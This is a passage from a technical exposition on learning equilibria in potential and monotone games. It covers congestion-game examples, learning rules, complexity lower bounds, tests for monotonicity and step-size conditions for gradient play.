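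Solving the least-squares problem directly, with one unknown per profile, avoids writing out the matrix. For the twenty advertisers, that means about a million unknowns, which is manageable. A harder requirement is that one party must have all the players' payoffs. An advertising platform that can simulate its bidders may be able to meet this requirement, but the bidders usually cannot.

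## Learning in a game that has a potential

Players who know that their game has a potential can reach an equilibrium by taking turns improving their own payoffs. However, a potential does not ensure that they take turns, so they need another way to avoid moving all at once.

### Four drivers and two routes

Four drivers travel between the same two towns every morning. Route A takes 10k minutes when k drivers use it, and route B takes 5k + 10 minutes. This is a congestion game, because the travel time on each route depends on how many drivers use it. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every congestion game has an exact potential. Here, the potential is the sum of the travel times the drivers would face if they joined their routes one by one. With all four on A, it is 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100. Drivers want short journeys, so here a driver who switches to a faster route lowers the potential.

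| Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Potential | Total minutes driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 40 | – | 100 | 160 |
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 15 | 75 | 105 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 65 | 80 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 25 | 70 | 85 |
| 0 | 4 | – | 30 | 90 | 120 |

When a driver switches routes, the old route's sum loses its last term, which equals the driver's old travel time. The new route's sum gains a term equal to the driver's new travel time. The potential therefore changes by exactly as much as the driver's travel time.

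Suppose all four drivers start on A. One switches to B and cuts their journey from 40 minutes to 15, and the potential falls from 100 to 75. A second driver switches and goes from 30 minutes to 20, and the potential falls to 65. Play stops there, with two drivers on each, because anyone leaving A would take 25 minutes instead of 20, and anyone leaving B would take 30. The same argument works in any finite game with a potential. Each improvement lowers the potential (or raises it, if players want high payoffs), so play can never return to an earlier profile. Since there are finitely many profiles, play must stop, and it can only stop where nobody gains by moving alone.

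This works even if nobody could write the potential down. Suppose a detour that the others know nothing about adds 12 minutes to driver 4's trip on route B. The game still has a potential, the old one plus 12 whenever driver 4 is on B, but the other three drivers could not calculate it. If driver 4 moves first, they go to B and save 13 minutes. Driver 1 follows and saves 10, driver 4 then returns to A and saves 2, and driver 2 takes their place on B and saves 10. The potential falls from 100 to 87, 77, 75 and then 65.

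### What happens when everyone moves at once

If all four drivers are on A, each sees that B would take only 15 minutes. If they all switch, B takes 30 minutes, and each driver sees that A would take only 10. They all switch back and take 40 minutes again. This two-day cycle can repeat forever, with the potential alternating between 100 and 90. The change in the potential matches a player's gain only when the other players stay put.

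Taking turns solves the problem but requires a schedule, while inertia works without one. Suppose that each driver who would gain by switching does so with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays for another day. From any split other than two and two, the chance of reaching two and two the next day is 3/8, so the drivers get there in under three days on average. Two hesitant drivers are enough here, but one is not. If only one hesitates and the other three always switch at once, those three always travel together, so the split is always four and none or three and one. No driver can tell from their own travel times how many of the others hesitate.

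Players who choose quantities can take small steps instead. The three firms approached their equilibrium when each moved by a tenth of its slope. If each moved by six tenths, the error in their total output would change sign and grow by 40% every round. A safe step also depends on the number of players, and a tenth is too large for twenty such firms.

### Learning rules, from more information to less

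Better-reply play requires players to move one at a time, each knowing what its alternatives would earn against the others' current choices. It reaches an approximate equilibrium quickly. Suppose there are n players, payoffs range from 0 to 1, and players move only when they gain at least ε. Any profile can be turned into any other by changing at most n players' choices, and each change shifts the potential by at most 1, so the potential varies by at most n. Each move in better-reply play raises the potential by at least ε, so there are at most n/ε moves. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) also note this bound in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games*. Twenty advertisers with a tolerance of 0.01 would make at most 2,000 moves.

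Joint-strategy fictitious play with inertia, a rule by Jason Marden, Gürdal Arslan and Jeff Shamma, lets players move simultaneously. For each route, a driver keeps a running average of how long it would have taken, given where the others went. Every day, the driver repeats yesterday's route with some probability and otherwise takes the one with the lower average. A driver therefore needs to know how long the other route would have taken, but not who was on it.

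Averaging is not enough without inertia. If all four drivers start on A, their averages are 40 for A and 15 for B, so they all switch to B. The averages become 25 and 22.5, so they stay for another day, after which the averages are 20 and 25 and they all go back. Their records are always identical, so they always choose the same route. With inertia, there is some chance that everyone repeats their choices for several days. If the rule gives recent days a fixed weight, the averages then come close to the current travel times. There is also some chance that only one driver then switches, which lowers the potential. Enough of these switches lead to an equilibrium, and the drivers stay there. Marden and colleagues proved that this happens with probability 1, provided no player is ever indifferent between two choices.

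Both rules can stop at any pure equilibrium. Log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume studied in 1993, favors the one with the best potential. At each step, one randomly chosen player picks each option with probability proportional to e^(payoff/τ), where τ sets how often players make inferior choices. Since the player's gain from switching equals the change in the potential, the long-run probability of each profile is proportional to e^(potential/τ). For the drivers, the exponent has a minus sign because a lower potential is better. They split two and two about 75% of the time if τ is 5 minutes, and about 94% of the time if it is 2 minutes. A smaller τ also makes it harder to leave a poor equilibrium, so play can take much longer to reach the best one.

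Marden and Shamma later gave a payoff-based version. Occasionally, a player tries another option for one round, compares the reward with that of the previous round, and uses the log-linear formula to choose between the two options. The comparison can mislead if two players experiment at once. If a driver on A and a driver on B swap routes on the same day, both still take 20 minutes, and each wrongly concludes that the other route is just as fast. All players must therefore experiment so rarely that they almost never overlap, which lets them take turns without a schedule.

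### When today's choices change tomorrow's game

A Markov game has a state that changes from round to round, partly in response to what the players do. For example, heavy traffic may damage a road and slow it down next month. Each player's policy gives the probability of each choice in each state. Each player tries to lower its long-run cost, in which a cost one round later counts γ times as much, for some γ below 1. A Markov potential game has one function of all the policies that tracks these costs. When one player changes its policy and the others keep theirs, the function changes by exactly as much as that player's long-run cost.

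Most research on these games studies independent gradient steps, where each player adjusts its own policy and treats the others as part of the environment. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) reviews this work. Fox and colleagues proved that the policies themselves converge when players can evaluate them exactly. Maheshwari and colleagues proved eventual convergence using only the state and each player's own realized payoffs, but did not establish how long it takes.

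Even congestion games usually lose their exact potential when they have states. Rosenthal's potential summed over time is usually not an exact potential, because a driver who changes policy also changes the future condition of the roads. The sum includes the effect of that change on everyone's journeys, while the driver's cost includes only the effect on their own.

In a Markov α-potential game, when one player changes its policy, the change in its long-run cost differs from the change in the potential by at most α. A policy change that cuts the player's cost by more than α therefore also lowers the potential. If α is zero, the potential is exact. Every game with costs between 0 and 1 meets this definition with α = 1/(1 − γ), because a constant function can serve as the potential, so the definition is informative only when α is much smaller than that.

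For congestion games whose roads or machines each change independently, given their own condition and load, Etesami proves that α can be

4nqγδ/(1 − γ)².

Here n is the number of players, q is the most resources one player can use at once, and δ is the most that one extra user can shift the probabilities of a resource's next condition. With four drivers using one road each, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, α is 1.44, compared with a largest possible long-run cost of 10. If δ is 0.01, α is 14.4, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible cost.

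Each player in Etesami's model sees the current state, its own choices and its own realized costs. It does not see what the others do. In the version for these congestion games, a player does the following in every round:

1. It observes the state and draws a choice from its policy for that state.
2. It sees its cost and scores every option. The option it chose gets cost × (1/probability − 1), and every other option gets −cost.
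3. It blends the scores into a running average for that state and caps extreme values.
4. It multiplies the probability of each option by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the option's average score rises. It then rescales the probabilities and keeps each of them above a small minimum.

Suppose a driver takes routes A and B half the time each, and a trip costs 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B. After a trip on A, the driver scores A at +0.6 and B at −0.6. After a trip on B, the driver scores B at +0.4 and A at −0.4. The scores average +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, which is each route's cost minus the driver's average cost of 0.5. The driver can therefore compare the routes while seeing only one cost a day. The scores leave out each trip's effect on future road conditions, and this omission is safe only if δ is small.

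Etesami bounds the Nash gap, the most that any player could reduce its long-run cost by changing only its own policy. With high probability, the average gap over T rounds is at most a term proportional to T^(−2/15), up to logarithmic factors, plus terms that vanish as δ goes to zero. So at least one of the first T rounds has a gap within this bound, but the last round may not.

This rate is very slow, since halving the first term takes about 180 times as many rounds. If the players instead keep their policies fixed while they collect data, the rate improves to N^(−1/6) after N rounds, and halving the error takes 64 times as many rounds. They can synchronize their policy updates without messages, because they all see the states and can count the visits to each.

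Earlier bounds have a factor that could grow with the number of states. Etesami removes it, but assumes that play visits every state within H rounds with probability at least p. The new bound has a factor of the square root of H/p, and H/p is at least the number of states because play can visit at most H states in H rounds. Ten machines with four conditions each have about a million joint states, which makes this factor at least 1,000. The step size in the proof also depends on the number of players, H and p, so someone has to supply those values.

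Outside congestion games, the guarantees are weaker in two ways. Etesami assumes that each player receives a signal from which it can estimate its options' long-run costs, instead of building that signal from realized costs as in the congestion case. The error also depends on α^(2/15), so even α = 0.001 contributes about 0.4 before the constants. If the potential is itself a discounted sum of a function of states and choices, as in the congestion case, the bound increases by only α.

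### Finding an exact equilibrium can take exponentially many bits

Babichenko and colleagues prove lower bounds on the number of bits that players may have to exchange to find a pure equilibrium of an exact potential game. For some constant c > 0, the bound is N^c bits for two players with N choices each, and 2^(cn) bits for 2n players with two choices each. Both bounds hold even if the players know that the game has a potential and use randomness. Like the earlier bounds for general games, they apply to every uncoupled rule.

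The proof starts from local search, the problem of finding a point on a known graph whose value is at least as high as each neighbor's. Alice and Bob each hold one number for every point, and the value of a point is the sum of their two numbers. In a game where n players have two choices each, the profiles are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and a player who switches choices moves the profile along an edge. A pure equilibrium of a potential game is therefore a corner where the potential is at least as high as at every neighboring corner.

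As in general games, checking a proposed solution takes little communication, but finding one can take a lot. Babichenko and colleagues show that finding one on a cube with N corners takes at least on the order of √N bits. A method David Aldous described in 1983 nearly matches this bound. It looks up about √N random corners, starts from the best and climbs. Only about √N corners are likely to be better than the starting one, so the climb is short.

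Turning local search into a game is harder, because Alice and Bob can hold any numbers in the search problem, while an exact potential game ties the players' payoffs closely together. Suppose Alice's team and Bob's team each choose a corner, and the game pays each team its own number for its corner plus a large bonus when the corners match. This game has a potential, but any matching pair is an equilibrium, because a single player who moves loses the bonus. The players could stop at any corner, so finding an equilibrium would not solve the search problem.

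Players can also randomize, and before 2020 nobody had shown that mixed equilibria of potential games were hard to find. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved bounds of N^c bits for two players and 2 to a constant times √n for n players with two choices each. Their basic game has two players who pick points a and b in some region and earn

u₁ = −distance(a, b) − ε·φ(a) and u₂ = −distance(a, b) − ε·φ(b),

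where φ is a landscape with hills and valleys and ε is small. Each player mainly wants to stay close to the other and slightly prefers lower ground, so the two creep downhill together and should stop only at the bottom of a valley.

If both players knew φ, they could find its lowest point without exchanging any messages. Babichenko and Rubinstein therefore split the information about each point between them and reward them for reporting their share truthfully. In the version with many players, those who control the position and those who report would have to move at the same time, which creates false equilibria like those in the matching game. Using two groups of reporters solves this, because one group can update its report while the players who control the position rely on the other.

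### Why real drivers settle much faster

The hardness results for mixed equilibria extend to approximate ones only if the tolerance ε shrinks exponentially as the number of players n grows. The bound of n/ε moves is then exponential too, so the two results are consistent. Drivers who don't care about saving half a minute can reach an approximate equilibrium quickly, even in a game where an exact one is too hard to find.

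Many real congestion games also have a simpler structure than the worst case. If 1,000 identical drivers choose between routes A and B, there are 2^1000 profiles, but the potential depends only on how many drivers take A. It therefore has at most 1,001 values, and one-at-a-time improvement stops after at most 1,000 moves. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a computer that knows all the delays can quickly find a pure equilibrium in any road network where all players have the same start and destination.

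Learning an equilibrium can be hard even in a congestion game, because every potential game can be rewritten as one. In the hard cases that Babichenko and Rubinstein construct, each player has many facilities that only they can use, and only they know what those facilities cost. Two players can avoid this difficulty by taking turns to make best replies. Neither switches to the same choice twice, because the other's reply to that choice already reached the highest potential possible with it. Two sellers with 100 prices each therefore need at most 200 moves to reach an equilibrium.

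### The equilibrium may be a poor one

The best split for the four drivers is two on each route, but this is partly luck. Suppose route B takes 41 minutes however many drivers use it. The only equilibrium now has all four on A, where each journey takes 40 minutes. If two used B, the average journey would take 30.5 minutes. Log-linear learning does not help, because the potential is also lowest at this equilibrium.

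The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. If delays are polynomials of degree d in the number of users, it can be as high as d raised to a power proportional to d. Anagnostides and colleagues show that this remains true for perfect equilibria, which survive when players occasionally make mistakes.

Requiring a perfect equilibrium helps in some games. Suppose two players each earn 1 if both choose the first of two options, and nothing otherwise. If both choose the second, neither gains by switching alone, so better-reply play can get stuck there. But a player who thinks the other might choose the first option by mistake should choose it too, so only the better equilibrium is perfect. Reaching a perfect equilibrium can be much slower, though. Anagnostides and colleagues construct potential games where best replies reach some equilibrium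 in a moderate number of steps but need exponentially many to reach a perfect one, and others where the reverse is true.

A designer can also charge the players. Suppose each driver on A pays a toll equal to the delay they cause the others, which is worth 10 minutes for every other driver there. The potential then equals the total driving time. If all four start on A, each faces 70 minutes in travel time and toll combined, so one leaves for B, which takes 41. The remaining three face 50, so another leaves, and the last two face 30 and stay. The designer needs to know the delays and how much drivers value their time, but the drivers still need to know only their own costs.

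## Checking whether a game is monotone

A game without a potential may still be monotone. If it is, small steps along each player's own payoff gradient lead to an equilibrium. Both properties depend on how strongly each player's choice affects the slopes of the others' payoffs. For each pair of players, a potential requires the two players' effects on each other to be equal, whereas monotonicity limits the sum of those effects.

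### One private number each

Suppose two players each choose a number, and their payoffs are

u₁ = −x₁² − g₁₂x₁x₂ and u₂ = −x₂² − g₂₁x₁x₂.

Only player 1 knows g₁₂, and only player 2 knows g₂₁. The payoff gradient is (−2x₁ − g₁₂x₂, −2x₂ − g₂₁x₁). If two profiles differ by d₁ in player 1's choice and by d₂ in player 2's, the inner product in the definition of a monotone game is

−2d₁² − 2d₂² − (g₁₂ + g₂₁)d₁d₂.

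The absolute value of d₁d₂ is at most (d₁² + d₂²)/2, with equality when |d₁| = |d₂|. The inner product is therefore never positive if and only if |g₁₂ + g₂₁| ≤ 4. The game has a potential if and only if g₁₂ = g₂₁, by the cross-derivative test.

| g₁₂ | g₂₁ | Sum | Monotone? | Potential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | No | No |

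Neither property implies the other. Suppose player 1 knows only that g₁₂ is 3. The game is monotone when g₂₁ lies between −7 and 1, but player 1 cannot tell from its own payoffs whether it does. Whatever g₁₂ is, some values of g₂₁ make the game monotone and others do not. In this game, player 1 could check monotonicity if player 2 announced g₂₁.

With (3, −3), gradient play with small steps spirals into the only equilibrium, (0, 0). With (3, 3), each player wants to move away from the other. At (1, −1) the slopes are (1, −1), so both players move farther from 0. If choices must lie between −1 and 1, then (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are equilibria as well as (0, 0).

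### The general test

For any number of players with smooth payoffs, let J(x) be the Jacobian of the payoff gradient. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, the effect of player j's choice on player i's slope. Its symmetric part is S = (J + Jᵀ)/2, which replaces each pair of entries on opposite sides of the diagonal with their average. The game is monotone exactly when

yᵀS(x)y ≤ 0 for every direction y and every profile x,

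or, equivalently, when S(x) never has a positive eigenvalue. This works because the change in the payoff gradient between two profiles is J accumulated along the line between them. Rosen's uniqueness theorem, from 1965, relies on a strict version of this test.

In the three-firm game, J has −2 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else, so

yᵀSy = −(y₁² + y₂² + y₃²) − (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)².

This is at most −1 times the squared length of y, so the game is strongly monotone with m = 1. The same formula works for any number of firms.

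Games in which players mix over a finite set of choices are much less likely to pass the check. Each player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so the diagonal entries of S are zero. S then has a positive eigenvalue unless every pair's effects on each other cancel exactly, as they do when two players have opposed interests.

### Payoffs in different units

As with the test for an exact potential, changing the units of one player's payoffs can change the result. *Small-Gain Nash* (Sharma, 2025) gives an example that, with all payoffs doubled, has g₁₂ = 20 and g₂₁ = 0.1. The sum is 20.1, so the game is far from monotone, yet gradient play in small steps converges. From (0, 1), a step of a tenth of the slope leads to (−2, 0.8), which is further from the equilibrium at (0, 0), but later steps converge to it.

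If we multiply player 2's payoffs by 200, each player's choice changes the other's slope by 20, while the players' own effects are 2 and 400. The largest eigenvalue of S is about −1, so the rescaled game is monotone. For payoffs of this form, some rescaling makes the game monotone exactly when g₁₂ · g₂₁ ≤ 4. No rescaling makes the (3, 3) game monotone, because the product is 9.

The rescaling is only a way of analysing the game. Both players keep their original payoffs and use the same step size. But someone has to choose the weights, and the right weights depend on both players' payoffs.

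### Why the test is hard in general

If all payoffs are quadratic, S is the same at every profile, so a computer needs to calculate its eigenvalues only once. Otherwise the condition has to hold at infinitely many profiles. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether a game with polynomial payoffs is monotone is strongly NP-hard when some payoff has degree 3 or more in the player's own choice. Unless P = NP, no method can decide this for every such game in time polynomial in the game's size, even if all the coefficients are small whole numbers.

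The proof takes any polynomial p in several variables and turns it into a game. Player 1 chooses all the variables except the last, player 2 chooses the last, and both earn p. The payoff gradient is then the gradient of p, so the game is monotone exactly when p is concave, meaning it curves downward or is flat in every direction. Earlier work had shown that deciding concavity is strongly NP-hard for polynomials of degree 3 whose variables lie in a box. The polynomial p is also an exact potential for the game. So knowing that a game has a potential, or even that the players share one objective, does not make monotonicity easy to check.

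### Certificates made of squares

Leon and colleagues get around the hardness by looking for a proof of a particular form. A sum of squares can't be negative, so writing an expression as a sum of squares proves that it is never negative. Their method has five steps:

1. From the payoff functions, calculate S(x) and the polynomial q(x, y) = yᵀS(x)y, where y has length 1. The game is monotone exactly when q is never positive.
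2. Choose a degree limit ℓ, called the level.
3. For a number λ, look for a way to write λ − q as a sum of squares, plus sums of squares multiplied by quantities that cannot be negative for allowed choices, plus multiples of quantities that are zero, such as 1 − yᵀy. Such an expression proves that q never exceeds λ.
4. Find the smallest λ that has a proof within the degree limit. This is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices that standard software can solve.
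5. If λ is zero or less, the game is monotone. Otherwise, raise ℓ and try again.

For the two players with g₁₂ = 3 and g₂₁ = 0, one can do this by hand. Here q is −2y₁² − 2y₂² − 3y₁y₂, and

−0.5 − q = 1.5(y₁ + y₂)² − 0.5(1 − y₁² − y₂²).

The first term is a square and the last is zero when y has length 1, so q is at most −0.5 and the game is monotone.

Leon and colleagues use the absent-minded driver as a small test. A driver on a road with two identical exits cannot remember, on reaching one, whether it is the first or the second. The payoff is 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both. If the driver continues with probability x at each exit, the expected payoff is x² + 4x(1 − x) = −3x² + 4x. The slope is 4 − 6x, so S is −6 everywhere, and the program returns a λ of about −6 at level 2. Since this is below zero, there is only one best probability,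 2/3.

The method is harder to use on larger games. On a laptop, a two-player game of degree 4 took about 0.05 seconds, and the certificate gave λ = −1. A program for a random two-player game of degree 8 took about 37.5 seconds, though it searched for the closest game with a certificate instead of deciding whether the original game was monotone. Leon and colleagues cite an estimate that problems of degree 4 or 6 are limited to about a dozen variables at most.

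In *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) measured how quickly computation time grows in a related task, finding the best strategy in one-player games. At degree 6, the average time rose from 0.09 seconds with two separate decisions to about 28 minutes with six.

Leon and colleagues also prove that a monotone game whose coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous distribution has a certificate at some finite level with probability 1. The result does not bound this level, which may be too high to compute. If a game is not monotone, λ stays above zero at every level, so the procedure can run forever without showing this.

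If λ is positive, a designer who can change the payoffs can make the game monotone by subtracting (λ/2)xᵢ² from each player's payoff, which lowers every eigenvalue of S by λ. For the players with (3, 3), λ is 1, so subtracting 0.5xᵢ² is enough. This change usually moves the equilibrium too.

Leon and colleagues can also find the nearest certified game directly. In one zero-sum game with no equilibrium, player 1 makes two moves with probabilities x₁ and x₂ and forgets the first before making the second. The bound is about 10. They found that the closest zero-sum game with a certificate drops only the term 10x₁x₂ from player 1's payoff.

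Like the potentialness score, all of these calculations need every player's payoff function. If the verifier has only estimates, it matters how far the largest eigenvalue is below zero. In the three-firm game, the largest eigenvalue of S is −1, so errors of less than 1/3 in every entry cannot make an eigenvalue positive. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) proves a similar result for games estimated from preference data. If the true game is strongly monotone, the estimated game is too once the number of samples passes an explicit threshold.

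### A check that takes one bit per player

A player who knows its own payoff function can calculate how each player's choice changes the player's own slope. It reports 1 if, at every allowed profile, the effect of its own choice is negative and larger in size than the sum of the sizes of its rivals' effects, and 0 otherwise. If everyone reports 1, J is diagonally dominant by rows, and gradient play in small steps converges to a single equilibrium.

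To see why, consider the player furthest from its equilibrium choice, at a distance D. That distance changes its slope by at least its own effect times D, in the direction that pulls it back. No rival is further away than D, so together the rivals can push it outward by at most the sum of their effects times D. The pull is stronger, so this player moves back. The same holds for whichever player is furthest at any moment, so the largest distance shrinks.

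This condition does not imply that the game is monotone. Suppose a leader earns −x₁² and five followers each earn −xᵢ² + 1.9x₁xᵢ. Every player reports 1, since 2 exceeds 1.9 for each follower and 0 for the leader. Play converges because the leader goes to 0 and the followers then do too. But if two profiles differ by 1 for the leader and 0.5 for every follower, the inner product is −2 − 2.5 + 4.75 = 0.25, which is positive, so the game is not monotone.

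This is because the one-bit check measures the distance between two profiles by the largest difference in any player's choice, while the usual definition of monotonicity uses straight-line distance. *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory with Applications to Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a process can contract under one measure of distance but not the other. *Non-Euclidean Enriched Contraction Theory for Monotone Operators and Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses a definition of monotonicity for the largest difference that involves only the coordinates where two profiles differ most.

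The three-firm game narrowly fails the check. Each firm's own effect has magnitude 2 and its two rivals' effects have magnitude 1 each, so each firm reports 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. At (31, 19, 9), every firm is one unit from its equilibrium output, but firm 1's slope is zero, so it has no incentive to move back. Gradient play still converges because firms 2 and 3 have slopes of 2 and move back first.

Simultaneous best replies do not converge there. They lead from (31, 21, 11) to (29, 19, 9) and then back. With two firms, the game would pass the check because 2 is greater than 1, and each round of best replies would halve the firms' distance from equilibrium. *Structural Solutions For Additively Coupled Sum Constrained Games* (2010) describes a condition of this kind, given by Gabay and Moulin, under which best-reply play converges when each player chooses one number. In *A variational inequality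 framework for network games* (2017), strong monotonicity is enough for convergence in games on networks when players move gradually towards their best replies, but the paper uses another condition when players jump straight to them.

Players can send a little more than one bit. In Sharma's check, each player reports a lower bound on its own effect and an upper bound on each rival's effect. A computer then looks for weights that make the game monotone after rescaling. In the leader's game, giving the leader twice the weight of a follower is enough. The bounds hold only on the region of profiles where the players calculated them. They also ignore signs, so the three-firm game narrowly fails this check too, whatever the weights.

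A check that keeps the signs works better for the firms. *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) splits J + Jᵀ into parts to show that a game is monotone if each player's payoff is concave in its own choice and convex (curving upward or flat) in its rivals' choices, and the total of all payoffs is concave in everyone's choices. Each player can check the first two conditions alone, so only the condition on the total involves everyone.

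In a market where firms choose quantities, the total payoff is the market's revenue minus all the costs. If the price formula is public, everyone can check the revenue part, and each firm only has to confirm that its cost per extra unit never falls as it produces more. The three-firm game passes this check, and so does a game with the curved price formula (200 − s)²/400, where s is total output, if three firms can each produce at most 44 units. The second game has no potential, because its demand is not linear.

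### Sellers who set prices

Chen, Jiang and Jasin (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-product Pricing*, use diagonal dominance to study sellers who each set the price of one product to maximise its revenue. Sales depend linearly on all the prices. For each product, the sizes of the other prices' effects on its sales must add up to at most μ times the size of its own price's effect on its sales, for some μ below 1. The sizes of its price's effects on the other products' sales must also add up to no more than this limit.

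Suppose each of three sellers sells 100 − 2p units, plus 0.5 units for every dollar each rival charges, where p is the seller's own price. Both sums are 1 and the effect of a seller's price on its own sales is 2, so μ is 0.5. The margin is wider in J, 4 against 1, because revenue is price times sales, which doubles the effect of a seller's own price on the slope of its revenue. The game is therefore strongly monotone and has one equilibrium. Chen and colleagues cite earlier results showing that sellers who learn only from their own revenue reach it.

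They also prove that the sellers' total revenue at equilibrium is at least a fraction 4(1 − μ)/(2 − μ)² of what a single owner could earn by setting all the prices. With μ = 0.5 this fraction is 8/9. The three sellers earn exactly this fraction, since each charges about $33.33 and earns about $2,222, while a single owner would charge $50 and earn $2,500 per product. With μ = 0.9 the guarantee falls to about a third.

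A seller can reach the equilibrium without its rivals' data, but it needs that data to confirm the condition. It can estimate how rivals' prices affect its own sales, but measuring how its price affects theirs requires their records. The one-bit check avoids this problem because it uses only the effects on the seller's own slope. The limit on μ is stricter than monotonicity requires. Because the own-price effect doubles in J, the game would be monotone for any μ up to 2. Chen and colleagues need μ below 1 because otherwise a single owner's revenue can be unlimited, which leaves nothing to compare the sellers with.

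### Refuting monotonicity from observed play

Players can test for monotonicity without reporting anything about their payoff functions beyond a few slopes. Suppose they have played two profiles, x and y. The inner product in the definition is a sum with one term for each player:

(vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y)) · (xᵢ − yᵢ).

Each player calculates its own term from its slopes and choices at the two profiles, then announces the term. If the terms add up to more than zero, the game is not monotone.

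In the game with (3, 3), suppose the players compare the profiles (1, −1) and (0, 0). Player 1's slope is 1 at the first and 0 at the second, so its term is 1. Player 2's term is also 1, and the total of 2 refutes monotonicity. If they compare (1, 1) and (0, 0) instead, each player's term is −5, and the total of −10 neither proves nor refutes monotonicity. If they compare two random profiles, with every direction between them equally likely, about 27% of pairs reveal that this game is not monotone. The chance that ten independent pairs all fail to reveal it is about 4%. In games with many players, the directions that reveal a violation can be much rarer.

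The test is more reliable when the two profiles are far apart. Suppose each slope estimate in the three-firm game is typically off by 1. If firm 1 produces one unit more in the second profile than in the first, and firm 2 one unit less, the true total is −2 and the typical error is 2. If each firm's output changes by ten units instead, the true total is −200 and the typical error is 20. Any player can also make a monotone game fail the test by announcing a large positive number.

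A total that is never positive does not prove that the game is monotone, however many pairs the players compare. *Equilibria of Fully Decentralized Learning in Networked Systems* (2023) studies a game in which Rosen's condition does not hold in general. In extensive numerical tests, the condition always held when the matrix describing the system was symmetric and diagonally dominant, with negative diagonal entries. For that case, the paper proves that the equilibrium is unique with two players but leaves uniqueness with more players as a conjecture.

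Refuting monotonicity does not prove that learning will fail either. In Sharma's example with g₁₂ = 20 and g₂₁ = 0.1, the profiles (1, −1) and (0, 0) give terms of 18 for player 1 and −1.9 for player 2. Their total, 16.1, refutes monotonicity. If player 2 multiplies its term by 200, the total becomes −362, which is consistent with the rescaled game being monotone and gradient play converging.

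## Learning in a monotone game, and choosing a safe step size

Players in a strongly monotone game can reach its only equilibrium by following their own payoff gradients in small steps. But how small the steps must be depends on everyone's payoffs.

### Rosen's theorems

*Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) proves that every concave game has an equilibrium. In these games, each player picks a point from a convex, closed and bounded set, such as an interval of outputs. Each payoff is continuous, and it is concave in the player's own choice when the others' choices are fixed. Concavity makes each player's set of best replies convex, and a fixed-point theorem then shows that there is a profile in which every player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices.

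Concavity alone allows several equilibria. In the two-player game with g₁₂ = g₂₁ = 3 from the previous section, each payoff is concave in the player's own choice, yet there are three equilibria when choices must lie between −1 and 1. For uniqueness, Rosen requires positive weights λ₁, …, λₙ such that

Σᵢ λᵢ · (vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y)) · (xᵢ − yᵢ) < 0 for all profiles x ≠ y.

For the proof, suppose x and y are two different equilibria. Player i cannot gain by moving from xᵢ towards yᵢ, so vᵢ(x)(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ 0, and for the same reason vᵢ(y)(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives (vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y))(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0 for every player. The weighted sum is then at least zero for any positive weights, which contradicts the condition.

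Weighting the players in this way is the same as rescaling their payoffs, and the right weights can again depend on private information. Suppose a provider divides bandwidth among bidders in proportion to their bids, and a unit is worth gᵢ to bidder i. *Bandit learning in concave N-person games* (Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos, 2018) shows that this game meets Rosen's condition with the weights 1/gᵢ. No bidder knows all of these weights, but the theorem only requires that they exist.

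### Why small gradient steps converge

Suppose all players move at once, and each follows

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + γ · vᵢ(x(t)),

where γ is the step size. A player whose new choice would fall outside its allowed range takes the nearest allowed one. Let m be the constant in the definition of a strongly monotone game, and let L limit how fast the payoff gradient can change, so that ‖v(x) − v(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all profiles. If the equilibrium x* lies inside the allowed range, then v(x*) = 0 and

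‖x + γv(x) − x*‖² = ‖x − x*‖² + 2γ⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ + γ²‖v(x)‖² ≤ (1 − 2γm + γ²L²) · ‖x − x*‖².

Strong monotonicity bounds the middle term, and L bounds the last one. If γ is below 2m/L², the factor in brackets is less than 1, so the distance to equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed proportion every round. This also holds if the equilibrium is on the edge of the range, because taking the nearest allowed choice never moves two profiles further apart.

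Each player's update uses only its own slope. The proof requires the sum of the players' terms vᵢ(x)(xᵢ − xᵢ*) to be negative enough, but no player calculates that sum, and single terms can be positive. In the three-firm game at (31, 18, 8), firm 1 already produces one unit more than at equilibrium. Its slope is +2 because its rivals produce too little, so its update moves it further from its equilibrium output. The slopes of firms 2 and 3 are both +5. A step size of 0.1 takes the firms to (31.2, 18.5, 8.5), which reduces their distance to equilibrium from 3 units to 2.4.

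Rosen studied a continuous-time version, where each player's choice changes at a rate proportional to that player's own gradient. The γ² term then disappears, so nobody has to choose a step size. Players who act in rounds have to keep that term small, which requires some idea of m and L.

### Estimating a slope from one reward

A player who sees only its rewards has to find its slope by experiment. It could try two nearby choices and compare the rewards, but the others may move between the two trials. Bravo and colleagues avoid this with an older method that uses a single reward. A player who chooses one number does the following:

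1. It starts from its current choice xᵢ, called the pivot, and flips a fair coin to get z = +1 or z = −1.
2. It plays xᵢ + δz, where δ is a small distance.
3. It receives a reward u and takes z · u/δ as its estimate of the slope.
4. It moves the pivot by γ times the estimate.

With the others' choices fixed, the average of the two possible estimates is

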